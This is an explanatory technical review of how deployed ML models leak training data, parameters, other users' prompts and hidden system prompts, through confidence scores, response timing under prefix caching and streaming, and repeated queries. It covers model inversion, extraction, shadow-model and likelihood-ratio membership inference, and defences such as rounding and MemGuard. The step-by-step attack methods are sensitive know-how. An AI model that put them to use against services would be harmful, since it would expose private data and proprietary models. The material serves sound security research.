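# How deployed AI models leak information through confidence scores, response times and repeated queries

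## What a model service reveals besides its answer

A deployed machine-learning model runs on its owner's servers and answers customers' queries, such as photographs or questions, usually over the internet and for a fee. The model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers set by training) and its training data stay on the server. Information leakage is what an outsider can still learn about the parameters, the training data or other customers by studying what the server sends and when. Research on it covers systems from the classifiers of 2015 to the language-model services of late 2026.

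*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) lists what an ordinary customer of a language-model service observes about their own requests: the time and content of each piece of output, usage counts, status codes, headers and billing records. A sample reply in OpenAI's documentation includes the lengths of the prompt and the answer, and how much of the prompt the server had already processed and stored. Services include some of this information by accident. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half the services tested included the server's own processing time in their replies, often in undocumented header fields. A side channel is an observable by-product of a computation, such as its duration or the size of a packet, that carries information about the computation's content.

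### From raw scores to streamed text

A classifier chooses among a fixed set of labels. Its last layer computes one raw score, or logit, for each label, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A classifier reports one of these probabilities, or the whole list, as its confidence score. The difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so an attacker who receives the log probabilities knows the logits, up to one constant added to all of them.

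A language model repeats this process, with tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of labels. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Softmax converts these logits into probabilities. The server draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text before the model computes the next set of logits.

Temperature controls how randomly the server picks each token. The server divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax, so lowering T widens the differences between options and raising it narrows them. In the example above, the top option's probability rises from 67% to 87% at T = 0.5 and falls to 51% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the server picks the most likely token every time. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a published specification for such services, allows temperatures from 0 to 2 and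 also nucleus sampling, a cut-off that restricts the choice to the most likely tokens.

Services differ in how much of this machinery they let customers see or adjust. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes an option that returns the log probability of each output token and those of the most likely alternatives. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting the temperature in a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, a model launched in October 2026, can return an error.

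Most chat services stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is generated, so users can start reading before the reply is finished. Streaming also exposes the delays between these pieces, which a reply sent all at once does not.

### Reading the prompt, then writing the reply

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes two stages in serving a request. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first output token. During decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time. Between the stages, the server keeps the key-value cache, which stores the intermediate results that later tokens will need from every earlier token at every layer of the network. Without it, the model would have to process the whole text again for each new token.

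Each stage adds to the response time. Time to first token covers waiting in the queue and prefill, so it grows with the length of the prompt. Inter-token delay depends on how fast the model decodes. The total wait is the time to first token plus the sum of the inter-token delays, and a customer can measure each of them.

Two common optimizations make these durations depend on content as well as length and load, so the durations reveal more. With a prefix cache, the server keeps the stored results after a request ends and skips work when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. With speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster when the text is easy to predict.

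Customers also share the system that runs the model. Sun and Xiao read the code and documentation of the mainstream serving engines and found that, at each step, all of them gather a batch of waiting requests, run the model once over the batch, and release the outputs. One customer's delay therefore depends partly on what the others have sent.

### Three positions and four secrets

What an attacker can learn depends on their position. A client queries the model like any customer and studies the replies. A co-tenant is a client with no special access who shares servers with a victim and wants to know what the victim typed. Yan and Zhang assume this attacker can use several accounts, word prompts freely, and repeat and time probes at will, but cannot see other users' prompts or the server's memory.

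The network observer watches a victim's encrypted traffic. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) lists internet providers, government agencies and someone on the same café Wi-Fi as examples. Encryption hides the words from this observer but adds only a small constant to the message's length. The observer can see the size of each packet and when it passes.

*SparSEEty* (2026) describes how someone who can monitor the server's memory accesses can recover prompts and replies, even when the service runs inside hardware meant to keep its operator out. This attack requires access to the machine itself, which none of the three positions provides.

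The secrets fall into four groups.

- **Training data.** Membership inference decides whether a given record was in the training set; training-data extraction recovers the text itself. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, treat extraction as the graver threat for that reason. Membership alone can still do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, a record's presence in the training set gives away the diagnosis.
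- **Model parameters and design.** These are commercial property. Gu and colleagues inferred from response times alone that one of OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, had a decoder-only architecture, a fact the company had not published.
- **Other users' prompts,** together with the replies. People bring medical, legal and private matters to chatbots.
- **Hidden instructions,** or system prompts: text that the operator of a service places ahead of the user's input and often regards as proprietary.

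| Secret | Client | Co-tenant | Network observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Confidence scores, repeated sampling | – | – |
| Parameters and design | Scores, log probabilities, response times | – | – |
| Other users' prompts | – | Faster replies when a guess matches stored work | Packet sizes and timing |
| Hidden instructions | Text of the replies | Faster replies when a guess matches stored work | – |

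A dash means that the position offers no particular advantage. Someone in that position may still be a threat, since a network observer can open an account and become a client.

### Why asking again helps

A single reading of almost any of these signals is unreliable. In *Timeless Timing Attacks*, Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues write a measured response time as R = t + b + J, where t is the average processing time, b is the average network time and J is random jitter from both. The attacker is trying to detect a small difference in t, which J obscures.

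Averaging digs it out. If each reading carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, the average of n readings has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose a service answers a stored prompt 50 milliseconds sooner than a new one, and the noise in response times has a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. An attacker can learn almost nothing from one reading. After 64 readings, the standard error is 200/8 = 25 milliseconds, so the gap is two standard errors, roughly the conventional threshold for statistical significance. This assumes that the attacker already knows the normal response time. If the attacker has to estimate that too, the same confidence takes 128 readings of each kind. A gap half as large would require four times as many readings.

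The same law applies to channels other than timing. When a service withholds a probability, a client needs more queries to learn it, but can still estimate it by repeating the same question and counting the answers. After 1,000 queries, the estimate of a 30% probability has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

An attacker on a real network needs more requests than the formula predicts. Van Goethem and colleagues counted the requests needed to detect a delay with 95% accuracy between a university in Belgium and a European data centre. A gap of 50 microseconds took 333 requests, 20 microseconds took 2,926, and 10 microseconds took 23,220. Applied to the 50-microsecond result, the square law predicts only about 8,300 requests for 10 microseconds. Their test compared percentiles, not averages, so the results would not be expected to match the formula exactly. Network jitter is also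 hard to model because, as Mayer and Sandin describe in *Time Trial*, it is skewed and has several peaks.

An attacker can also reduce σ instead of raising n. Van Goethem and colleagues put two requests into a single network packet, so that both had the same delays on the way in, and looked only at which answer came back first. This let them detect a 10-microsecond gap with 11 pairs of requests, down from 23,220 requests.

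Repetition does fail in some circumstances, and several defences try to bring those about.

At a temperature of zero, the model gives the same reply to a repeated query every time, at least in principle, so further replies add no information. The same is true if the server stores and reuses its answers, or if it always adds the same noise to the score for a given query.

A probe sent to a service with a prefix cache is itself cached, so repeating it gets a fast response whatever the victim did. Gu and colleagues avoided this by writing new prompts of random letters for each measurement. McDonald and Bar Or inserted random extra spaces so that no two of their queries were identical.

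*The noise is correlated.* A busy server slows many readings in a row, and averaging cannot remove an error that the readings share. If every pair of readings in the example above had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error would never fall below about 63 milliseconds, and a 50-millisecond gap could never reach two standard errors, however many readings were taken. The usual remedy is to interleave readings of the two conditions. Gu and colleagues took 250 readings of each condition in random order, so that slow periods affected both alike.

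A network observer is also limited because the victim decides how often to send a message. The observer can practice as much as they like on traffic from their own account, as McDonald and Bar Or did by sending 100 phrasings of one question 100 times each, but may see the victim's conversation only once.

### Judging how good an attack is

Most of these attacks produce a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a record was in the training set or whether a conversation was about a particular topic. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real cases the attack catches. The false-positive rate is the share of other cases it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Unlike the other two, precision depends on how common the real cases are.

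Take a network observer looking for conversations on one forbidden subject, with a detector that catches 99% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. One conversation in 10,000 is a target. Among 10,000 conversations the detector finds the target with near certainty and also flags about 100 innocent ones, so precision is 0.99/(0.99 + 99.99), or about 1%. In general, for a base rate p,

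$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Some papers report the difference TPR − FPR, under the name "advantage". The detector here has an advantage of 0.98, which looks close to perfect.

A detector normally gives a graded score, and the attacker picks the threshold above which to raise the alarm. Raising the threshold tends to increase precision and lower recall. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it summarizes the detector's performance in one number. A perfect detector scores 100%, but the score of one that guesses at random is about the share of test cases that should raise the alarm, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

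McDonald and Bar Or tested their attack on a fairly even mix of target and background conversations, then projected its precision to 10,000 background conversations per target. For several services, the projected precision is 100% when the attack is set to catch a fifth of the targets and 10.5% when it is set to catch half. One false alarm among 2,343 background conversations, a fifth of the 11,716 they collected, would give exactly 10.5%. The 100% therefore probably means there were no false alarms in a couple of thousand background conversations, which are too few to establish a false alarm rate below one in 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections conservatively.

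Researchers now often use a different measure for membership inference, largely because of *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), which criticized the reliance on average accuracy. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody, but only the first endangers anyone in particular. The paper therefore fixes the false-positive rate at a very low level, such as 0.1%, and reports the true-positive rate there. By this measure, a simple attack with 60% average accuracy on an image classifier identified no members.

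They preferred this pair of rates to precision because the rates do not depend on the proportion of members in the population, which is often unknown. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, object that the attacker cannot ignore that proportion. If one candidate in ten is a member, an attack that catches 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of only 53%. Jebreel et al. count an attack as a real threat only if its precision is at least 95%, because anything lower leaves a person room to deny being a member.

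That standard suits an attacker who has to prove something about a named individual, but it is too high for one who only needs to narrow a search. The detector with 1% precision cuts 10,000 conversations to about 101, with the target almost certainly among them. That may be enough for a police force that can investigate a hundred people.

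## Confidence scores as a route to training data and model parameters, 2015 to 2022

In the mid-2010s Google, Amazon, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, sold machine learning as a service. A customer uploaded a table of data, the company trained a classifier on it, and the customer could then query the classifier or, on some services, charge others to query it. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) found that all four services returned high-precision confidence scores along with the labels. Within about a year, three research groups showed that a client could use such scores to reconstruct faces, copy models and identify training records.

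### Model inversion: from a name to a face

Model inversion means working backwards from a model's output to the input, or part of it. An early version, from 2014, targeted a model that recommended doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The attacker knew a patient's dose and most of their medical details, tried every possible value of one genetic marker, and kept the value that fitted best, allowing for how common each was. This works only if the unknown input has few possible values. The face images in the next experiments had 10,304 pixels each, far too many to try every combination.

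In October 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, replaced trial and error with a guided search. Their attacker knows a person's name, which is one of the labels of a face-recognition model, and looks for the image x that gets the highest score for that name:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f_{\text{name}}(x)$$

The search starts from a blank image. At each step, the attacker works out how brightening each pixel slightly would change the score, then adjusts all the pixels a little to raise it. An attacker with the model's parameters can calculate these effects directly, but a client who can only query the model has to estimate them by changing one pixel at a time, which takes about two queries per pixel, or 20,600 per step. The client needs the confidence score to do this because such a small change would rarely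 alter the label.

Fredrikson and colleagues tested the attack on models trained to recognize 40 people. They asked paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to match each reconstruction to one of five photographs or answer that the person was not there. With the simplest model, which had a single layer, the workers were right 75% of the time overall, and identified the target in up to 87% of the cases where the target was present. Guessing would succeed about one time in six. The two models with hidden layers recognized faces more accurately but yielded worse reconstructions, one a faint outline and the other a blur. Reconstructing a face from either of these models took 11 to 21 minutes with access to the parameters, and the researchers estimated that it would take 50 to 80 days through queries alone.

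Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, objected that the face-recognition attack had recovered an average of the features that characterize a class, not an actual training photograph. The average looks like somebody only because each class in face recognition contains one person. When they inverted a model that sorted pictures into classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks, they got blurry images that nobody could recognize. They raised a similar objection to the warfarin attack. The link between the gene and the dose is a medical fact, so the attack worked almost as well on patients whose records were not in the model's training data.

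The objection is right about the faces, though a recognizable average of one person's photographs still discloses something about that person. The objection applies less well to another experiment in the 2015 paper. BigML hosted a decision tree, a model that classifies by asking a series of branching questions, built from a survey about steak preferences that also asked whether people had cheated on their partners. The attacker knew most of a respondent's other answers and could download the tree, including the number of training records on each branch. Everyone the attack identified as having cheated had admitted it, but the attack found only 21% of those who had. Its precision was much worse for people whose answers were not used to build the tree, and a general fact about steak eaters would not explain that difference. Without a downloaded model, the attack's precision was 86% on this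 survey and only 39% on a second survey, about pornography.

Inverting deep networks required a different method. According to Jia, in *The Secret Revealer*, earlier attempts had not produced convincing results. The newer attacks search only among the outputs of an image generator trained on public pictures, so every candidate at least looks like a face. Papers using this approach later reported success rates above 90%.

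Those rates are doubtful because the usual test was worse than the human line-up of 2015. It counted a reconstruction as a success if a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs, identified it as the target. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) ran reconstructions that did not resemble the target through such classifiers. Depending on the set-up, the classifiers accepted between 74% and 98% of them, but less than 1% of ordinary photographs of other people. The attacks had evidently produced images that exploit quirks common to models trained on the same data. Ho and colleagues then reassessed 27 attack set-ups, using a multimodal language model as the judge, and found high false-positive rates throughout.

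### Solving for the parameters

Tramèr and colleagues went after the model itself. Their simplest case is logistic regression, a classifier with two labels that all the services supported. It multiplies each of the d features of an input by a weight, adds up the products and an intercept β, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

The attacker chose x and receives p. Rearranging gives

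$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

The left side is now known and the right side is linear in the unknowns, so each query gives one linear equation. Finding the d weights and the intercept takes d + 1 equations, none of which can follow from the others. Randomly chosen inputs almost always meet this condition. With fewer queries, infinitely many models fit the replies.

Three queries are enough to recover every parameter of a logistic regression model with two features. For example, the input (0, 0) might return 62.25%, whose log-odds are 0.5, so the intercept β is 0.5. If the input (1, 0) returns 92.41%, or 2.5 in log-odds, the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. If the input (0, 1) returns 37.75%, or −0.5 in log-odds, the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.

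Copying logistic regressions trained on public data this way took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, even the largest would have cost less than 10 cents to copy. Because the size of the training set doesn't affect the cost, a customer could have a service train a model on a huge data set, copy it cheaply, and never pay for another prediction.

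The attacks also worked on live services. Tramèr and colleagues copied a ten-label digit classifier hosted by Amazon in 70 seconds, using 650 queries, one for each of its parameters, at a cost of 7 cents. Copying an income classifier took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents, including the queries used to work out how Amazon sorted numbers into ranges before feeding them to the model. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The researchers had trained the original models in their own accounts, so the tests established what the interfaces allowed without copying any other customer's model.

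Decision trees have no smooth formula to solve, so on BigML, Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence score to identify which end point an input reached. They varied one feature at a time, looked for changes in the score, and narrowed down the value at which the tree branched. Extracting a tree for credit decisions took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes. This method can miss a branch when two end points have the same label and score, but the services also accepted queries with some features left blank, and these exposed the tree layer by layer.

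Neural networks were harder to copy. Their equations are not linear, so the solver may find only an approximate match. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries still produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. At five queries per parameter, a network with 100 million parameters would need 500 million queries.

An attacker can also recover training data with fewer queries by copying the model first. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to make an approximate copy of the single-layer face model, then ran the inversion on their own computer and recovered all 40 faces. They calculated that inverting all 40 through the interface would have taken about 20 times as many queries. Their calculation appears to allow only one search step per face, whereas the 2015 attack averaged between five and six on this model, so the real saving was probably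 larger. Copying takes more queries when the scores are withheld, but it is still possible, as the next section explains.

### Membership inference with shadow models

Neither inversion nor extraction generally reveals whether a particular record was in the training set. Shokri and colleagues designed an attack for that question. It relies on the fact that classifiers often behave differently on records they were trained on, typically by being surer of the answer. The attacker cannot see this difference in the target directly, because they do not know which records are members, so they build imitations for which they do know. The attack has five steps:

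1. Gather records that resemble the target's training data.
2. Train several "shadow models" on them, with the same service that trained the target if possible.
3. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of new ones, and mark each list of scores "in" or "out".
4. Train an attack classifier to tell the two kinds of list apart, with a separate one for each of the target's labels.
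5. Query the target with the record in question and give its scores to the attack classifier.

An attacker who has no data for the first step can invent some. They start with a random record, change a few features at a time, and keep the changes that raise the target model's confidence. For records of shopping habits, this took an average of 156 queries per invented record. The method might not work for high-resolution images, which have too many possibilities to explore.

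Shokri and colleagues tried the attack on Google's and Amazon's services without knowing what kind of model either had built. The data included shopping histories, places that Foursquare users had visited in Bangkok, census records and Texas hospital stays. Half of the test records were members of the training set, so guessing would give a precision of 50%. For models that sorted 10,000 customers into 100 shopping styles, the attack's median precision across the styles was 94% on Google and 74% on Amazon's default settings, and it found nearly all the members. When the attack was prepared with invented records instead of real ones, its precision on Google fell only to 90%, but it found just 53% of the members. The hospital model leaked less, with an overall attack precision of 66%, though precision exceeded 85% for more than 20 of the 100 medical procedures that the model predicted.

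The main cause was overfitting, which means that a model has learned peculiarities of its training records that do not carry over to new ones. A large gap between accuracy on training records and on new records is the usual sign. The shopping data show the pattern clearly, since the same 10,000-record task becomes harder to generalize as the number of styles increases:

| Shopping styles | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Precision of the attack |
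|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

More styles also mean more scores in each reply, so the table does not isolate the effect of overfitting. Overfitting does not fully explain the attack's precision either. With other settings, Amazon produced a model with a wider accuracy gap than Google's, but the attack's median precision on it was lower, at 84%.

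Later researchers found that much of this setup was unnecessary. *ML-Leaks* (2018) used a single shadow model instead of a set and did not require knowing the target model's structure. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) used no shadow models. Its attack computes the loss, −log p, where p is the model's confidence in the correct label, and classifies the record as a member of the training set if the loss is below a threshold. Its accuracy was close to that of the original attack.

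The even split between members and non-members makes all these results look better than they would if members were rare. On the 100-style Google model, a precision of 93.5% and a recall of 99.4% imply a false-positive rate of about 7%. If only one candidate in 100 were a member, precision would fall to about 13%.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the loss-threshold attack averaged 60% accuracy but identified no members at a low false-positive rate. It classified the 1% of images with the lowest loss as the most likely members, and was right about only 48% of them. It was right about all of the 1% with the highest loss, which it classified as non-members. The attack beat chance almost entirely by ruling images out, which does little harm.

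A low loss can mean either that the model memorized the image or that the image is so easy that any decent model would get it right. To tell which, the attacker has to know how a model would score that image with and without having trained on it.

Carlini and colleagues therefore trained up to 256 shadow models on random halves of the available data, so that each image was in the training set of half the models and absent from the other half's. They put each model's confidence in the correct label on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), because there the scores roughly follow a bell curve. For each image this gives two curves, one for the "in" models and one for the "out" models, each described by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The attacker then queries the target once, converts its confidence to a score s, and computes

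$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

where N is the height of the bell curve at s. A high ratio points to membership. If the two distributions were known exactly, no other test based on that score could catch more members at the same false-positive rate.

Suppose the target is 98.2% confident about each of two images, which is a score of 4, and all the standard deviations are 1. The first image is unusual, and its score averages 1 in "out" models and 4 in "in" models, so its ratio is about 90. The second is easy, and its score averages 4 in "out" models and 4.5 in "in" models, so its ratio is 0.88, which is slight evidence against membership. A single threshold on the loss would give the same answer for both.

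The table compares three attacks on two standard sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 labels) and CIFAR-100 (100 labels). It gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | True-positive rate, CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy, CIFAR-100 | True-positive rate, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with attack classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
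| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The new attack is only a few points more accurate on average than the older shadow-model attack, but at the low false-positive rate it finds 17 to 28 times as many members. If one candidate in ten is a member, about 90% of the candidates it flags at that rate on CIFAR-10 are members, and about 97% on CIFAR-100.

Carlini and colleagues also report true-positive rates of 2.2% and 11.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, or one false alarm per 100,000 non-members. These results deserve less weight because each test had only about 25,000 non-members, so even ten repetitions together would produce only two or three false alarms at that rate.

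Some records were much more exposed than others. When Carlini and colleagues added deliberately mislabelled pictures to the training data, these were far easier to detect than ordinary ones, because a model is unlikely to give the wrong label unless it was trained on that example. Leakage was also less closely linked to overfitting than it had seemed. Models with wider gaps between training and test accuracy tended to leak more, but some models with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in how many members the attack found.

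The attacker must already have the record, its correct label and plenty of similar data. Computing power was less of a problem for these small classifiers, since training 256 shadow models at six minutes each takes about a day. An "offline" version did only slightly worse. It uses only "out" models, so the attacker can train them before choosing a target. The method has kept improving. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports true-positive rates more than 25% above those of strong earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

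LiRA may not work as well on a carefully trained commercial classifier. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) repeated the attack on models trained with stronger measures against overfitting, some of which started from a model already trained on other data. Both changes weakened the attack considerably, and starting from an already trained model also made the classifiers more accurate. The ratio of the loss on new records to the loss on training records was the best warning sign they found that a model was vulnerable. This ratio may account for some of the hundredfold differences, since a model can be equally accurate on both kinds of record and still be much more confident about the ones it has seen.

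They also removed an advantage that attackers had in earlier tests. Researchers had usually set the threshold for flagging a record as a member by using the target's scores for known members and non-members, which a real attacker does not have. When Jebreel and Sánchez set the threshold from the shadow models alone, the false-positive rate missed its intended level. When members made up 10% or less of the candidates, precision often fell substantially from near-perfect levels.

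At very low false-positive rates, retraining with a different random seed also changed much of the set of records that the attack flagged. Ranking records by likelihood ratio gave steadier results, although the very top of the ranking still changed between runs. A company that wants to find and remove its most exposed records would therefore need to run the test several times.

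## Rounding or hiding the scores, and what labels alone give away

Early attacks on classifiers mostly relied on confidence scores, so the obvious defense was to return fewer or less precise scores. A service can do this without retraining the model or changing the predicted label.

### Fewer decimals and fewer labels

Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the scores of their single-layer face model and reran the query-based reconstruction attack. With scores rounded to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognizable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image at all. The attack relies on measuring how the score changes when one pixel changes slightly, and a coarsely rounded score usually stays the same. A blank image would probably score about 1/40, or 0.025, for each of the 40 people, which rounds to zero at the 0.1 setting even after a slight change to any one pixel. The researchers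 concluded that services could avoid such attacks with negligible effect on honest users, but they had not tried adapting the attack to the rounding.

An attacker could adapt by copying the model first and then inverting the copy, whose scores are exact. Rounding hinders copying less than it hinders inversion. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals, the most BigML offered, made no difference to their equation-solving attack on classifiers with several labels. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone. Rounding protected decision trees better, because the attacker uses scores to tell a tree's end points apart. Three or four decimals spoiled the attack on most of the trees tested. For deep networks, *ES Attack* (2020) reports that rounding to two decimals did not hinder copying, and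 that copies of digit classifiers were still over 80% accurate when the scores were rounded to 0 or 1.

Shokri and colleagues tested similar measures against membership inference on neural networks that sorted shopping and hospital records into 100 classes. Random guesses about whether a record was in the training data would be right half the time.

| What the service returns | Attack accuracy, shopping | Attack accuracy, hospital |
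|---|---|---|
| All 100 scores | 92% | 83% |
| The top three scores | 92% | 83% |
| The top score | 89% | 82% |
| All scores, to one decimal | 89% | 81% |
| The label only | 66% | 73% |

Cutting the list to three scores made no difference, presumably because most of the evidence comes from the model's confidence in its top choice. The likelihood-ratio attack also needs only the confidence in the correct label.

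Hiding the scores altogether helped much more. Shokri and colleagues attributed the remaining leakage to the model's mistakes, since it assigns different wrong labels to members and non-members. A simpler explanation fits the shopping figures, which is that the attack in effect called every correctly labelled record a member. The model was right about 66% of new records. If it was also right about 99% of its training records, this rule would catch 99% of members with a precision of 0.99/(0.99 + 0.66), or 60%. The label-only attack achieved the same two figures. On the hospital records the rule would give a precision of about 63%, and the attack reached 67%, so the wrong labels may have helped a little there.

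None of these measures changes the predicted label, but some honest users need more than the label. Rounding to one decimal place turns scores of 96% and 99.9% into 1.0, although a well-calibrated model would be wrong 40 times as often at 96%. A clinic that sends doubtful scans to a specialist needs to see that difference, and returning only labels hides every such difference. Most users lose very little when a service returns only the top three scores, but this restriction also does very little to prevent leaks.

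### Recovering a rounded score

Rounding a score hides the dropped digits only from a client who sends a single query. Suppose a logistic regression model with two labels gives a record a score of 0.78, and the service reports 0.8. From that one response, the client learns only that the score lies between 0.75 and 0.85.

The client now changes one feature of the record and watches for the reported value to flip. It changes to 0.9 when the feature is 0.938 units higher and to 0.7 when the feature is 0.334 units lower. At those two points the true score must be 85% and 75%, or 1.735 and 1.099 in log-odds. In logistic regression, log-odds change in a straight line as a feature changes, so the original record lies 0.334/(0.334 + 0.938), or 26.3%, of the way from the lower value to the higher one:

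$$1.099 + 0.263 \times (1.735 - 1.099) = 1.266$$

Log-odds of 1.266 correspond to a score of 78.0%.

The client can find each flip by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. If each range starts two units long, the client needs about 22 queries to locate both flips to within 0.001 units, which gives the score to within 0.01 percentage points. Each further decimal place takes three or four more queries per flip.

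This is exact only for a model of this kind with a continuous feature. In a deep network the log-odds follow a curve, but near the record a straight line often approximates it well.

### Fresh noise and fixed noise

A service can also add noise to the scores. A client can average this noise away by repeating a query, unless the service adds the same noise every time it receives the same input.

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) adds noise designed to defeat membership inference. The service trains its own membership classifier, which uses a record's scores to estimate the probability that the record was in the training set. For each query, the service looks for the smallest change to the scores that brings this estimate to 50%, while keeping the same top label and ensuring that the scores still add up to one. The service cannot know which classifier an attacker will use, but a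 change that misleads one classifier often misleads others trained for the same task.

The owner also sets a budget ε for the average distortion. If the necessary change has size d, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to all the scores, the service applies it with probability

$$p = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{d},\ 1\right)$$

and otherwise returns the true scores.

Jia and colleagues tested this defence on location records, hospital stays and images of tissue. Without it, the attacks were between 58% and 81% accurate. On the location records, with a distortion budget of about 0.8, none of the attacks did better than guessing, including two that the researchers had adapted to the defence. A total change of 0.8 moves 40 percentage points of probability from some labels to others, so a user might see 55% where the model computed 95%. The label is still correct, but the score is much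 less useful.

Jia and colleagues also saw that the service must not make a new random choice between true and altered scores for each query. Suppose d is 0.8 and the budget is 0.24, so p is 0.3. A client who repeats a query gets two different lists of scores, measures the distance between them and works out that p is 0.3. The list that appears in about 30% of the replies is the altered one, and the other is the true one. To prevent this, the service rounds each feature of the record to a coarse grid and runs the result through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same random-looking number. The service uses this number to decide whether to alter the scores. The decision stays the same if the client repeats the query or changes the record too little to reach another grid cell.

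An attacker can still query neighbouring records. Moving one feature into the next grid cell produces a new hash, and therefore a new random choice, even though the true scores may barely change. The location records have 446 yes-or-no features, so each record has 446 neighbours that differ in a single feature. If the noise were as likely to raise a score as to lower it, averaging over the neighbours would remove much of the noise. With MemGuard, the attacker would get a mixture of true and altered score lists, unless the budget was large enough for the service to alter them all.

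The attacker can also ignore the scores and study the labels, which MemGuard never changes.

### Distance from the decision boundary

When a service returns only labels, one threshold remains. This is the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another. In the example above, the switch comes at a score of 50%, when the feature is 2.53 units lower. For logistic regression, the shortest distance from a record to the boundary is

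$$\text{distance} = \frac{|w \cdot x + \beta|}{\lVert w \rVert} = \frac{1}{\lVert w \rVert}\left|\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right|$$

where ‖w‖, the length of the list of weights, is the same for every record. Ranking records by distance is therefore the same as ranking them by confidence.

Points on the boundary are also enough to copy a model's labels. Tramèr and colleagues used a method from 2005 that finds such points for a linear classifier and solves for the weights. It took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. The copy's confidence scores may still differ from the original's, because labels do not show how steeply the score changes near the boundary. The researchers also trained a copy on the service's answers, then repeatedly queried the service on inputs for which the copy's predictions were least certain. For linear classifiers with two labels, this gave over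 99% agreement after 827 queries on average. For small neural networks, it gave 99.2% agreement on test data after 108,200 queries, which would have cost about $54 at Google's minimum price.

In July 2020, *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues) and *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang) both used a record's distance from the decision boundary to infer whether it was a member of the training set. Models tend to classify their training records with higher confidence, so these records should lie farther from the boundary. On Li and Zhang's most overfitted classifier for the CIFAR-10 photographs, the average distance was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members.

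Both groups measured the distance with HopSkipJump, an algorithm for finding the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier change its label:

1. Start from a random image that the model labels differently from the record.
2. Move towards the record, halving the remaining range each time, until the label is about to change.
3. Query small random variations around this point to find out which way the boundary runs.
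4. Use that direction to reach a point on the boundary that is closer to the record, and repeat from step 3.
5. When the queries run out, call the record a member if the distance is above a threshold.

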